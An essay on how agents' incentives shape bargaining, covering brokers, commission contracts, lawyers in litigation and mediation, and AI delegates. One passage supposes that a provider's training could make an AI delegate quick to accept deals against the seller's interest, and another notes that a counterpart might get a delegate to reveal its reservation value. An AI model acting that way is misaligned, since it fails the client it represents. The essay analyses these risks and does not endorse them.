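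This correction could be too large, because if agents write better listings for their own houses, the wording partly measures the extra effort that Levitt and Syverson's theory predicts. Still, the 3.7% difference is no longer good evidence that agents on commission do less for their clients than for themselves. The incentive exists, but agents may resist it, for example because they want clients to recommend them.

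### Paying for toughness

An owner who wants a tougher agent can pay commission on only part of the price. If the agent earned a quarter of everything above $310,000, they would get $2,500 at $320,000 and $5,000 at $330,000. They would hold out for $330,000 whenever the chance of getting it was above 50%. That is too tough for the owner, who would prefer the sure $320,000 unless the chance was above 70%.

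An owner may nevertheless want an agent who is tougher than they are, because a buyer who knows this will offer more. Cai and Cont (2001), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, analyse a seller who pays commission only above a minimum price and lets the buyer see the contract. The agent gains nothing from a sale at the minimum, so the buyer has to offer more than that. Suppose the agent and the buyer settle halfway between the minimum and the most the buyer would pay. A buyer willing to pay up to $330,000 then pays $315,000 if the minimum is $300,000, and $322,500 if it is $315,000. But with the higher minimum, the agent will turn away a buyer whose limit is $310,000, even though the owner would have wanted the sale.

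The seller has to set the minimum before anyone knows what the buyer will pay, and Cai and Cont show that the seller usually gains by setting it high enough to risk losing some sales. In one of their numerical examples, the agent and the buyer fail to reach a deal 39% of the time. This loses only about 16% of the total gains from trade, because the buyers whom the agent turns away are those who value the good least. The seller does over 65% better than one who ignores the strategic value of the contract. The failures happen because the contract gives the agent a reason to refuse low offers, not because of bad guesses or hurt feelings, since the agent and the buyer in the model know everything relevant when they bargain.

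Cai and Cont's real-world example is the American car dealership, where most salespeople earned 25 to 30% of whatever the buyer paid above the dealer's invoice price. The invoice price is higher than what the dealer ultimately pays, because manufacturers typically return 2 to 3% of it after the sale and offer other rebates. A salesperson therefore has no reason to sell below the invoice price, even when the dealer would still profit.

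A high minimum has a drawback when the result depends on how hard the agent works at bargaining, for example by researching customers. Cai and Cont find that a higher minimum then goes with weaker incentives and less effort, so a seller should give better agents more freedom to set the price. The contract also works only if buyers know its terms and expect the seller to keep them when a low offer comes in, and if the agent can't make a secret deal with the buyer. A dealer who sells hundreds of cars can build a reputation for sticking to the minimum, but a family selling one house can't.

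Contracts that distort an agent's preferences may help explain why real negotiations often break down, even though people who bargain face to face in the laboratory usually capture nearly all the available gains. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) argue in *Bargaining through agents* that the difference arises because real bargaining usually takes place between agents. In their experiment, bargaining through agents was substantially less efficient than bargaining between principals. This shows that agents can cause breakdowns, but they may not be the main reason breakdowns are more common outside the laboratory. Real principals also face larger stakes and know less about each other than most experimental subjects do.

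Agents can also be softer than their principals. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) used a version of the ultimatum game in which proposers could hire agents from a competitive market to make their offers. The other side received significantly higher offers when proposers had to use agents than when proposers made the offers themselves. Several earlier experiments had not found this. Choy and colleagues conclude that delegation can raise or lower offers, depending on the other side's power to reject them and on the agent's contract.

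To see how the two could combine, suppose the parties are dividing $100, and an offer of $30 has an 80% chance of acceptance, while an offer of $45 has a 95% chance. The proposer makes $56 on average from the lower offer and about $52 from the higher one. An agent who earns $5 only if the other side accepts makes an average of $4.00 from the lower offer and $4.75 from the higher one, so it will give away more than the proposer would. If the other side couldn't refuse, the agent would not have this reason to be generous.

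A payment for reaching agreement can also make principals more flexible if they receive it themselves. A $5,000 bonus to each side for completing the house sale would widen the $30,000 zone to $40,000. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) studies such a bonus in a game where both sides bid simultaneously. Each side normally has a reason to overstate its demands, but a large enough bonus makes honesty the best strategy whatever the other side does. An earlier experiment by Parco and Rapoport found that the bonus made bargaining more efficient, though people were far less honest than the theory predicts.

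### What the representative knows

Even an unpaid representative can lose a deal by being unsure of the least the principal would accept. Lax and Sebenius (1991), in *Negotiating Through an Agent*, analyse agents with this uncertainty, which is common when the principal must ratify the deal. The more uncertain these agents are, the more they demand.

Suppose the broker never asked the owner for a limit and thinks it is equally likely to be $295,000 or $305,000. Selling at $300,000 is then as likely to cost the owner $5,000 as to gain them $5,000. A broker who weighs the loss more heavily than the gain will hold out for more, perhaps $302,000. If the owner's real limit is $300,000 and the buyer will go no higher than $301,000, the sale falls through even though both principals wanted it. The broker looks tough but is only being cautious on the owner's behalf. In *Negotiating Through an Agent*,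 the agent's demands also rise with their dislike of risk.

The broker could avoid the problem by asking the owner. In the experiment by Lingo and colleagues, all participants, including the representatives, prepared face to face in groups of three for fifteen minutes. This gave the representatives a good opportunity to learn what their groups wanted. A broker who took on a house over the phone may not have had that opportunity.

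Agents also carry information between the two sides. Valley, White and colleagues (1992) studied this role in *Agents as information brokers*. A buyer may tell a helpful agent that they could pay up to $330,000 without realising that the agent works for the seller. According to *Optimal Agency Relationships in Search Markets* (Curran and Schrag, 2000), until shortly before the paper was written, all agents in American house sales represented sellers and had a duty to pass on whatever buyers told them. Buyers then increasingly hired their own agents, who had to keep this information confidential. Without a duty of confidentiality, an agent whose pay rises with the price has a reason to leak the buyer's limit to the seller.

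A leak hurts a buyer who wanted to keep their limit secret, but it sometimes saves a sale. Suppose the seller makes one final offer to each buyer, and buyers have limits of either $310,000 or $330,000. If the two kinds are equally common, a seller who can't tell them apart does best to ask for $330,000, and loses half the sales. An agent who reveals each buyer's limit lets the seller ask the poorer buyers for $310,000, so every house sells. If only one buyer in four has the higher limit, the seller would ask everyone for $310,000 without the leak. The leak then saves no sales and costs each richer buyer $20,000.

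Curran and Schrag also find that either system can produce larger total gains, using a fuller model in which people who fail to agree go back to searching. Leaks may help sellers reach agreements sooner, but a seller who learns that a buyer loves the house may ask too much and lose the buyer who would have benefited most. If buyers' own agents are at least as good at finding houses, quicker deals are enough to make confidentiality better overall. Two studies that Curran and Schrag cite found that deals were quicker when buyers had their own agents.

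### Who earns from an AI delegate's deals

The company that provides an AI delegate may charge a commission, even though the delegate itself has no use for one. If a platform took 2% of each completed house sale, the owner would need a price of about $306,100 to keep $300,000, and the bargaining zone would shrink from $30,000 to about $23,900. This is a rule effect, because the owner's calculation is the same whether a person or a program negotiates.

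With an AI delegate, the stake effect would apply to the company that provides it instead of to the agent. Whatever its commission rate, the company earns 97% as much from a sale at $320,000 as from one at $330,000, and nothing if the buyer leaves, so it would prefer a delegate that took the first decent offer. The company wouldn't need to tell the delegate to act against the seller. Training that counts completed deals as successes could make the delegate quick to accept offers, even though it has no commission to gain, as a human agent does.

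Charging a monthly subscription would remove the company's reason to favour a deal over no deal. But the company pays for the computing power each extra message uses, so it might still prefer short negotiations. A more serious conflict would arise if shops paid the company for each purchase its delegates made. The buyer's delegate would then resemble the agents in the old American system, who showed buyers round houses while working for the sellers. Competition for users might restrain the company, provided users could tell they were paying too much.

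Information can be lost even when the representative is unpaid, because the representative and the principal are separate. An AI delegate could reduce the loss by asking the owner about limits and moving dates before it spoke to any buyer, and by asking again whenever it was unsure. The owner would then have to trust it with the reservation value, which a clever counterpart might get it to reveal.

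The owner could also copy Cai and Cont's contract without paying a commission, by giving the delegate no authority to sell below $315,000. Like any limit on a delegate's authority, this one would raise the price only if buyers believed the owner wouldn't change it.

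## Whether lawyers help or hinder settlement

A broker on commission earns nothing until a deal closes, but a lawyer who charges by the hour earns more the longer a dispute lasts, and so might drag it out. Lawyers may also help disputes settle, because people in a lawsuit are often angry and overconfident, and a lawyer who has seen many similar cases may be the person best placed to talk them into settling.

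Suppose a plaintiff is suing for $200,000 and has a 50% chance of winning, and each side will spend $50,000 if the case goes to trial. On average, a trial is worth $50,000 to the plaintiff and costs the defendant $150,000. The bargaining zone is therefore $100,000 wide, equal to the two sides' combined trial costs.

Much of that $100,000 would go to the lawyers, so most of what the clients save by settling is income their lawyers lose. The clients also rely on the same lawyers to tell them whether an offer is good. In *How Lawyers' Intuitions Prolong Litigation*, Wistrich and Rachlinski (2013) observe that most lawsuits settle, but often only on the eve of trial, after the clients have paid for most of the work. They doubt that greed is the whole explanation, partly because lawyers who run up needless bills may damage their reputations. Many lawyers also avoid mentioning settlement first,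 for fear of looking weak.

The argument that lawyers help settlement starts with their clients' optimism. A plaintiff who sees an 80% chance of winning will want at least $110,000, and a defendant who puts the plaintiff's chance at 30% will pay at most $110,000. If either side is any more optimistic, there is no amount both will accept, though both would be better off settling. Lawyers are less emotionally invested in the quarrel and can compare it with other cases, so they may bring the two estimates closer together.

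### How coolly lawyers judge an offer

*Psychology, Economics, and Settlement* (Korobkin and Guthrie, 1997) compared lawyers' judgments of settlement offers with those of college students playing litigants. Korobkin and Guthrie varied details that shouldn't matter to someone comparing only the likely financial results, such as whether an offer looked like a gain or a loss. These details influenced the lawyers much less than the students. Korobkin and Guthrie suggest that this difference may help explain why so many lawsuits settle.

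Calm judgement doesn't always favour settlement. A frightened plaintiff might accept $40,000 in the case above, while a calm lawyer would advise against it. A lawyer's influence doesn't always serve the client either. If a plaintiff refuses a good offer because they have misjudged their chances, a lawyer can correct the mistake. But if they refuse because they want a court to say publicly that they were wronged, a lawyer who persuades them to settle has replaced their goal with a financial one. Korobkin and Guthrie consider lawyers' influence efficient only when the client is making an error.

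Wistrich and Rachlinski tested 108 lawyers on the $200,000 case. Roughly half advised the plaintiff, who had a final offer of $60,000, and the rest advised the defendant, who could settle for $140,000. Each offer was $10,000 better than the average result at trial. But 44% of the plaintiff's lawyers favoured settling, compared with 24% of the defendant's. This fits a common pattern in which people prefer a certain gain to a gamble but will gamble to avoid a certain loss.

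The experiment included no lay people, so lawyers may still resist this effect better than their clients do. In an earlier experiment by Rachlinski, using a different case, the gap among law students was much wider, at 77% against 31%. But most of the lawyers on both sides turned down an offer that was better than the average trial result.

Lawyers don't seem to be unusually reflective either. Wistrich and Rachlinski gave 247 lawyers a three-question test in which the obvious answer to each question is wrong. The lawyers averaged 1.46 correct answers, about the same as Harvard undergraduates. Other studies they review found that lawyers tend to be too optimistic about their own cases. Practising lawyers predict verdicts better than law students do, but they give too little weight to other lawyers' estimates, even though averaging two estimates would reduce their errors. Not being a party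 to the dispute probably helps, but it doesn't stop lawyers from coming to believe their own side.

### Refusing an offer that beats the verdict

Real cases show how often refusing a settlement offer turns out badly. In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008) examined 2,054 Californian civil cases in which settlement talks failed and a judge, jury or arbitrator decided the result. In 61% of them, the plaintiff won no more than the defendant had last offered, and these plaintiffs lost an average of $43,100 by refusing. In 24%, the defendant had to pay at least what the plaintiff had last demanded, and refusing cost these defendants an average of $1.14 million.

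A refusal that turns out badly isn't necessarily a mistake. A plaintiff with an even chance of winning $200,000 should refuse an offer of $20,000, because a trial is worth more than that on average, but half the time they will lose and regret refusing. The definition of an error also seems to cover plaintiffs who received no offer and then lost.

On average, the refusals look more sensible. The study's figures imply an average last offer of about $112,000, an average last demand of about $667,000 and an average award of about $536,000. Before legal costs, then, plaintiffs and defendants each did better as a group at trial than they would have by accepting the other side's last proposal. However, a few enormous awards strongly affect these averages, and a settlement between the offer and the demand would have saved both sides the cost of a trial.

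The study can't show whether lawyers caused the failures, because every party had a lawyer and the study left out cases that settled. The lawyers' experience, law school and firm size did little to predict errors, but the type of case mattered. Plaintiffs' error rate was 81% in medical malpractice, where lawyers commonly work for a share of the award, and 44% in contract disputes, where they usually don't. Much of this gap may arise because malpractice plaintiffs won only about 20% of their cases, compared with 63% in contract disputes.

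Still, how a lawyer is paid should matter. A lawyer on a *contingency fee* takes a share of what the client receives, often a third, and gets nothing if the client loses. In the $200,000 case, a $60,000 settlement pays this lawyer $20,000 immediately. A trial pays about $33,300 on average but takes up to $50,000 worth of work, so the lawyer should usually want to settle. The client doesn't pay for that work. They keep $40,000 from the settlement or an average of about $66,700 from a trial, so they should want to refuse the offer unless they dislike the risk. Under an hourly fee, both preferences reverse, because the client gains $10,000 on average by accepting and the lawyer gives up most of the trial fees by settling.

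The claim that lawyers prolong disputes for profit therefore applies much better to hourly lawyers than to those on contingency fees. But overconfidence can counteract contingency lawyers' incentive to settle. Kiser and colleagues cite research in which these lawyers were as confident as other lawyers but won only 42% of their cases, compared with 56% for the whole sample.

### An arms race in New Jersey

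Even if lawyers do nothing to help the two sides agree, each side may need one because the other might hire one. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) studied 814 public-sector pay disputes in New Jersey from 1978 to 1995, mostly between towns and their police officers. If the two sides couldn't agree, the default was *final-offer arbitration*, in which each side proposed a pay rise and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two proposals.

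When neither side had a lawyer, employers won 41% of the cases. They won 19% when only the union had a lawyer and 71% when only the employer did. When both had lawyers, employers won 45%, which was not significantly different from 41%.

To see when this is a prisoner's dilemma, let *a* be what a side gains, and its opponent loses, if only that side hires a lawyer, and let *x* be what the lawyer costs. If neither side hires one, both get 0. If only the union does, the union gets *a* − *x* and the employer gets −*a*. If both do, the lawyers' effects cancel out and each side gets −*x*.

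If the employer has no lawyer, the union gets *a* − *x* by hiring one and 0 otherwise, so it should hire one when *a* is greater than *x*. If the employer has a lawyer, the union gets −*x* with one and −*a* without, so it should again hire one when *a* is greater than *x*. The same reasoning applies to the employer. When *a* is greater than *x*, each side therefore does better with a lawyer whatever the other does, but together they pay 2*x* for the same result they would have reached without lawyers.

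In New Jersey, *a* probably exceeded *x*. After accounting for the offers, Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that a lawyer raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. They estimate legal fees at about $5,000 for a union and up to $15,000 for an employer, and the long-run value of a 1% pay rise at $2,000 to $3,000 per officer. They conclude that hiring a lawyer would pay for itself in a bargaining unit of five to ten people.

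That may be a little low for employers. If the two offers are 2 percentage points apart, raising the chance of winning by 25 points is worth half a point of pay, or $1,000 to $1,500 per officer. An employer who pays $15,000 needs ten to fifteen officers to break even, which is still a small police force.

Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978, but in 67% from 1990 to 1995. By the end of that period, each side used one about 90% of the time. Employers were slower to start using lawyers, perhaps because they had to learn from losing, or because they hoped unions would hold back too. The same parties often met again, so in theory they could have agreed to do without lawyers. Some union contracts elsewhere provide for a fast form of arbitration that usually bans lawyers.

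These disputes had already failed to settle, so they don't show whether lawyers cause impasse. A town that hired a lawyer and then settled isn't in the data. The prospect of legal fees could even encourage settlement, because both sides save money by avoiding them.

One result does suggest that lawyers brought the sides closer. From 1978 to 1983, when the average gap between the final offers was two to three percentage points, the gap was about 0.6 points smaller if the employer had a lawyer. Ashenfelter and colleagues think these lawyers made inexperienced employers more realistic. They found no such effect in later years, and none for the unions' lawyers in any period.

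Lawyers may also choose cases they expect to win, which would make them look more effective than they are. Ashenfelter and colleagues reply that a lawyer in a pay dispute can strengthen a weak case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer, whereas the facts of a dismissal or a divorce are mostly fixed before the lawyer arrives. This makes it less likely that lawyers turned away weak cases. But well-run unions might both hire lawyers and prepare better evidence, and the data can't rule this out.

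Randomly offering people lawyers avoids the problem. Ashenfelter and colleagues cite an experiment by Seron and colleagues in which tenants who were offered lawyers had significantly fewer bad outcomes, and one by Stapleton and Teitelbaum that found a benefit for juveniles accused of delinquency. An experiment by Greiner and Pattanayak on appeals to administrative judges found at most a modest benefit. These experiments support the idea that lawyers can help their clients win, but they didn't measure whether lawyers made settlement more likely.

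Ashenfelter and colleagues found a similar pattern in three older sets of data. These came from studies of arbitration over dismissed workers (Block and Stieber), civil claims that went to arbitration in Pittsburgh (Adler, Hensler and Nelson), and child custody in California (Mnookin, Maccoby and others).

| What the study measured | Neither side had a lawyer | Only this side did | Only the opponent did | Both did |
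|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal cases won by the union | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Share of the claim awarded to the plaintiff | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| Mothers awarded physical custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

The custody figures are the hardest to interpret, since fathers who didn't want custody had little reason to hire a lawyer. The Pittsburgh figures show that an arms race can happen without a strict prisoner's dilemma. Against a defendant without a lawyer, a plaintiff who pays a lawyer a third of the award keeps about 55% of the claim, slightly less than the 60% they would get alone. Against a defendant with a lawyer, the plaintiff keeps 43% with a lawyer and 24% without one. Hiring a lawyer saves the defendant 36% of the claim if the plaintiff has no lawyer and 17% if the plaintiff has one. If the claim is large enough to justify the defendant's fee, the defendant hires a lawyer,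 the plaintiff then does better by hiring one too, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

### Mediation with and without lawyers

Mediation gives more direct evidence about settlement, because researchers can compare parties who bring lawyers with parties who don't. *Representation in Mediation* (Wissler, 2010) analysed 644 disputes between separating parents in Maine. The parents settled everything in 58% of cases when neither had a lawyer present, 56% when one did and 44% when both did. Partial settlements were more common when both had lawyers, at 39% compared with 22% in each of the other groups, so the share of cases with no agreement was about the same in all three.

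Parents with lawyers also had higher incomes and longer marriages, and were more likely to be arguing about money as well as children. These differences all made a full settlement less likely and a partial one more likely. When Wissler accounted for them, the effect of having lawyers shrank greatly.

The gap was larger in a pilot programme at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the American agency that handles workplace discrimination complaints. Wissler reports settlement rates of 68% when neither side had a representative, 45% when one did and 31% when both did. But the mediators rated the cases with representatives on both sides as the most complex and as having the strongest evidence of discrimination. People probably hire lawyers for disputes that would be hard to settle anyway.

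At the US Postal Service, employees who complained of discrimination settled 62% of the time without a representative, 50% with a lawyer and 65% with a union representative. The people responding to the complaints settled slightly more often with a lawyer than without one. Few people on either side brought lawyers, so these comparisons are rough, but they don't suggest that having a representative in itself prevents settlement.

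The settlement rate can also be a poor measure of whether a lawyer helped. A lawyer who stops a client from signing away a strong claim lowers the rate but does the job well. To check how often this happens, researchers would need to know what offers people received and which they turned down. Wissler notes that this information is missing.

Conversely, lawyers may change a negotiation without changing the settlement rate. Poitras, Stimec and Roberge (2010), in *The negative impact of attorneys on workplace mediation outcomes*, studied workplace disputes in Quebec. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Definition of Mediation and the Mediation Process*, mediations with lawyers settled as often as those without, took no longer and left people just as satisfied with their agreements. But the parties were less likely to reconcile, though people who bring lawyers may have trusted each other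 less from the start. Reconciliation may matter more than the settlement to people who have to keep working together.

Comparing cases with and without lawyers also hides a good deal of variation among the cases with lawyers. Welsh and Shestowsky point to data suggesting that clients take part in many of their lawyers' settlement negotiations. In Ohio civil mediations, where everyone had a lawyer, Wissler found that cases were more likely to settle when the lawyers cooperated with each other.

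### Cheap representation on both sides

An AI delegate can provide some of a lawyer's emotional distance, since it isn't a party to the dispute. But lawyers aren't parties either, and they still tend to overrate their own side. A delegate that hears only its client's account could make the same mistake, even without any emotional involvement. The client could check the delegate's estimate of the case by giving both sides' documents to a fresh copy of the model, without saying which side is asking. Averaging the answers of several copies would probably help less than averaging the estimates of several lawyers, because the copies are likely to share the same errors.

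Wistrich and Rachlinski's experiment would be easy to repeat with a model. If copies advising the plaintiff agree to accept $60,000 more often than copies advising the defendant agree to pay $140,000, they may be imitating people's dislike of sure losses. A model that compares each settlement with the average outcome at trial should agree to both. Passing this test wouldn't prove that the model could judge a real lawsuit, where nobody supplies the chance of winning.

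The arms race is a rule effect, so it should carry over to AI delegates. They make *x* small, so almost everyone has a reason to use one if it improves their results at all. People who go without may do as badly as New Jersey employers did against unions with lawyers. Once both sides have a delegate, the waste is small as long as delegates stay cheap. But if extra computing power produces better arguments, each side has a reason to keep buying more until another dollar spent brings in less than a dollar, and the contest could become expensive again.

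The arms race could weaken if each side can quickly match the other. Ashenfelter and colleagues point out that New Jersey cases often took months, so a side that hired a lawyer early had time to benefit before its opponent responded. If the opponent could respond instantly, hiring first would bring no advantage, and there would be no dilemma. Somebody negotiating with an AI delegate may be able to get their own within minutes, but only if they know they are facing one. This is one reason to require delegates to identify themselves.

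The New Jersey contest was also unusually wasteful because the arbitrator could choose only between two pay offers, so one side's gain was the other's loss. When there are several issues to trade, good representatives on both sides could find deals that their clients would have missed, which might justify the cost of hiring them.

An AI adviser's constant availability may also help. In Maine, 27% of parents whose lawyers did not attend the mediation scheduled another session, presumably to get advice before deciding, compared with 8% of those whose lawyers attended. A parent with an AI adviser on their phone could ask about an offer during a break.

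## How a cooperative lawyer's reputation can commit a client

In New Jersey's pay disputes, towns and police unions seem to have fallen into a prisoner's dilemma because each side could hire a lawyer. Gilson and Mnookin (1994) argue in *Disputing Through Agents* that lawyers can also help clients escape one. Two people in a lawsuit may both prefer a quick, open exchange of information to a long fight, but neither can trust the other to be open. If each hires a lawyer with a reputation for openness, they only need to trust each other's lawyers.

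### Why both sides hide things

Gilson and Mnookin imagine a plaintiff and a defendant who disagree about how to divide $100. Each has some information that helps their own case and some that harms it. Before the judge decides, both hand over an envelope of information at the same time, and each can disclose everything or hide whatever harms them. If one side hides information, the other has to spend $15 to force it out, and even then gets only some of it.

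If both disclose, the judge awards each of them $50. If both hide, the judge still divides the money equally, but each has spent $15 and ends up with $35. If only one hides, that side gets $70. The other side is awarded $30 but has spent $15, so it ends up with $15.

The plaintiff does better by hiding, whatever the defendant does. Hiding gets the plaintiff $70 instead of $50 if the defendant discloses, and $35 instead of $15 if the defendant hides. The same is true for the defendant, so both hide and get $35 each, although each would have gotten $50 if both had disclosed.

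A contract would solve the problem if a court could enforce it. The two sides can easily agree to limit the number of witnesses they question. A promise to disclose everything important is much harder to enforce, because a judge who hasn't seen the files can't tell what was withheld. Even a side that knows the other is hiding something may be unable to prove it.

A lawsuit also has many stages, so each side could punish the other for hiding information at one stage by hiding its own at the next. In theory, this threat doesn't work if both sides know when the lawsuit will end. Both will hide information at the last stage, because there is no later stage at which to punish them. Neither then gains by being open at the stage before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first stage.

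Real people may not reason so far ahead. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reviewed over half a century of experiments and found inconclusive evidence for the theory's prediction that people cooperate less as they gain experience. How much people cooperated at the start also depended on features of the game that shouldn't matter in theory. Repetition within a lawsuit may therefore encourage some cooperation, but neither side can count on it.

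### Choosing lawyers in the open

Gilson and Mnookin then add a stage before the lawsuit, in which each client has to hire a lawyer and reveal whom they have hired. Some lawyers are cooperative and have a reputation for disclosing everything. The more aggressive lawyers are called *gladiators*. A client who has hired a cooperative lawyer can switch to a gladiator for free if the opponent has hired one. Once the lawsuit begins, neither client can change lawyers.

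| First choices | Result if nobody can switch | Result if a client with a cooperative lawyer can switch |
|---|---|---|
| Both hire cooperative lawyers | $50 each | $50 each |
| Only the plaintiff hires a gladiator | Plaintiff $70, defendant $15 | $35 each |
| Only the defendant hires a gladiator | Plaintiff $15, defendant $70 | $35 each |
| Both hire gladiators | $35 each | $35 each |

Switching removes the chance to exploit a cooperative opponent. A plaintiff who hires a gladiator now gets $35 whatever the defendant does, because a defendant with a cooperative lawyer will switch to a gladiator. A plaintiff who starts with a cooperative lawyer gets $50 if the defendant does the same, and $35 otherwise. When both hire cooperative lawyers, neither can gain by choosing differently, so this is an equilibrium.

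Mutual hostility is also still an equilibrium. If the plaintiff is certain that the defendant will hire a gladiator, the plaintiff gets $35 whether they start with a gladiator or start with a cooperative lawyer and then switch. But starting with a cooperative lawyer is better if there is any chance that the defendant will cooperate.

This depends on switching being free. If switching costs $5, a plaintiff who starts with a cooperative lawyer gets $50 against a cooperative opponent but only $30 against a gladiator. That beats the certain $35 from starting with a gladiator only if the chance of meeting a cooperative opponent is above 25%, so two suspicious clients may both start with gladiators. If switching costs more than $20, a client who meets a gladiator is better off keeping the cooperative lawyer and accepting $15, which again makes it possible to exploit an open opponent.

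Gilson and Mnookin think real lawsuits roughly fit these assumptions. The name of the plaintiff's lawyer appears on the complaint, and the defendant needs a lawyer even to ask for more time to answer it. At that point neither client has spent much. A client who switched lawyers later would have to pay the new one to learn the whole case. If that costs more than the $20 the client could gain by suddenly starting to hide things, it has the same effect as a ban on switching.

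### What keeps the lawyer cooperative

A client who can't change lawyers may still persuade the lawyer to change tactics. In the example, a client gets $70 instead of $50 if their lawyer hides something, so the client would pay the lawyer up to $20 to do it. The lawyer will refuse if a reputation for openness is worth more to them than that.

A reputation for cooperation could be worth more to a lawyer than a bribe, because clients should pay extra for a lawyer who raises their result from $35 to $50. A lawyer who charges each client $3 extra and expects 20 more clients has $60 to lose. With only five clients left before retirement, the lawyer has $15 to lose and might take the bribe. Gilson and Mnookin doubt that retirement matters much in practice, since people who have cooperated for decades tend to see themselves as cooperative, but they note that the Maghribi traders dealt with a similar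 problem by holding an agent's sons responsible for their father's business.

Somebody also has to notice when a lawyer hides things. The opposing lawyer is the most likely to notice, because they know the facts of the case. They don't need proof that would satisfy a court, since they only have to warn other cooperative lawyers.

This creates the first of two dangers that Gilson and Mnookin identify, collusion between the lawyers. Each client relies on their own lawyer to report the other lawyer's misconduct, so two lawyers who charge by the hour can pick fights and each tell their client that the other side started it. Schelling pointed out to Gilson and Mnookin that the temptation to mislead clients begins before the lawsuit. A cooperative lawyer who tells a client that the opponent has hired a gladiator will lose the work, so the lawyer has a reason to call the gladiator cooperative.

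Gilson and Mnookin reply that a client who ends up with the worst result will realise what happened, and the lawyer's reputation will suffer. A client can easily see this when a known $100 is at stake, but someone going through their only divorce may have little idea what result they should have got.

Lawsuits that combine many similar claims give some reason to worry about lawyers who repeatedly deal with each other. American federal courts often send such cases to a single judge to prepare them for trial, and the same lawyers lead one set of cases after another. Public Citizen's *The role of repeat players in aggregated litigation* describes research by Burch and Williams, who found signs, in limited data, that plaintiffs' lawyers and defendants may benefit at the plaintiffs' expense. *It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side* (2019) acknowledges this risk but argues that experienced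 lawyers may help one-time plaintiffs enough to justify it.

The second danger is that a client will corrupt a cooperative lawyer. A client who provides much of the lawyer's income can threaten to leave unless the lawyer withholds a damaging document. A large firm can resist this better because it doesn't depend much on any single client. But many firms divide their profits according to how much work each lawyer brings in, so the lawyer running the case may still depend heavily on that client.

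Professional rules can make the lawyer's position harder. Under the American rules that Gilson and Mnookin examined, a client could usually choose any lawful strategy, and a lawyer who disliked it was not always free to withdraw. One lawyer whose client wanted to stop cooperating warned the opposing lawyer by saying "en garde". The warning protected his reputation but may have betrayed the client's confidence.

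Gilson and Mnookin suggest that clients agree at the start to let a cooperative lawyer quit over any disagreement about strategy. The client gives up some control over the lawyer, but can then make a promise that the opponent can believe.

### Divorce lawyers and commercial litigators

If this account is right, lawyers should cooperate most when they often meet the same opponents and both clients gain from cooperation. Gilson and Mnookin find these conditions among divorce lawyers in northern California. Divorcing parents usually share an interest in their children's welfare and in keeping legal costs down. The lawyers specialise, work in the same area, and seldom depend on one client for their income.

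Mnookin discussed cooperation with 20 Californian specialists, and five members of a professional academy for divorce lawyers then gave in-depth interviews. The members knew each other and largely agreed on who was cooperative and who was combative. Cooperative members exchanged documents informally and rarely insisted on formal questioning. Several turned away clients who wanted a fight. In Los Angeles and New York, where the legal communities are larger, even members of the same academy seemed more hostile.

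The interviews are evidence that these reputations exist, but not necessarily that they commit clients to cooperating. One lawyer said that most people look for a lawyer whose style matches their own feelings about the dispute. If peaceful couples hire peaceful lawyers, their divorces might have gone smoothly with any lawyer. A lawyer's reputation commits clients in the way Gilson and Mnookin describe only if some of these clients would otherwise have hidden things.

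Gilson and Mnookin offer two explanations for why commercial litigation had become more hostile. One is that some defendants had nothing to gain from cooperating. In New York in the 1970s, a defendant who lost paid at most 6% interest for the period before judgment, while market rates were 10.5% in late 1974 and 21.5% by late 1980. A company that owed $1 million and could earn 15% on it made $90,000 for each year it delayed. If that exceeded its legal fees, the company did best when both sides fought, so the dispute wasn't a prisoner's dilemma and a cooperative lawyer couldn't solve it.

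The other explanation is that commercial lawyers became too numerous to know each other. In 1960, fewer than a dozen American firms had more than 100 lawyers, but by 1986, 251 did. Lawyers who rarely face the same opponent twice find it hard to earn a reputation for cooperation, and may decide they are better off being combative.

Most litigators say they cooperate until the other side stops, and so claim to be neither cooperators nor gladiators. This resembles *tit-for-tat*, a strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat works well when each player can see clearly what the other did. But a lawyer may mistake a reasonable objection for obstruction and retaliate, and the opponent then retaliates in turn. If two tit-for-tat players misread each other at random, they end up cooperating only half the time, even when mistakes are rare. Gilson and Mnookin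 think this could explain why there is so much conflict among lawyers who all say they never start it.

### An experiment with law students

In *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, Croson and Mnookin (1997) tested the stage in which clients choose lawyers by having Harvard law students play for real money. Each student chose one of three "lawyers" to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for them. One lawyer always cooperated, one never did, and the third played a mix of moves that the student had written down beforehand. If both students chose the cooperative lawyer, they earned $5 each, and if both chose the uncooperative one, they earned $3 each. If one student chose the cooperative lawyer and the other chose the uncooperative one, the first earned $1 and the second earned $7.

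Forty students chose a lawyer once and could not switch, and 17.5% of them chose the cooperative lawyer. Another 46 students could switch if they chose the cooperative lawyer and their opponent did not, and 76.1% of them chose the cooperative lawyer. The share of cooperative moves was 39.0% in the first group and 80.4% in the second. All nine students who had the chance to switch did so, six to the uncooperative lawyer and three to a mixture.

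The 80.4% is based on the students' first choices. After the nine switched, about 64% of the moves were cooperative. But 26 of the 46 students, or 57%, were in pairs where both had the cooperative lawyer. In the first group, random pairing would have put only about 3% of students in such pairs, so the effect was very large.

Being able to switch increased cooperation because far more students chose the cooperative lawyer in the first place, presumably because they could no longer lose by it. As a seminar participant pointed out to Croson and Mnookin, if students had made the same first choices as before, it would have reduced cooperation, because those who met an uncooperative lawyer would have stopped cooperating too.

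The "lawyers" in the experiment were fixed rules, so a student couldn't bribe them, threaten to take business elsewhere, or wonder whether they deserved their reputation. The results show that people will use an agent to commit themselves when everybody knows exactly how the agent behaves, but the experiment didn't test whether concern for reputation is enough to make a human lawyer behave that way.

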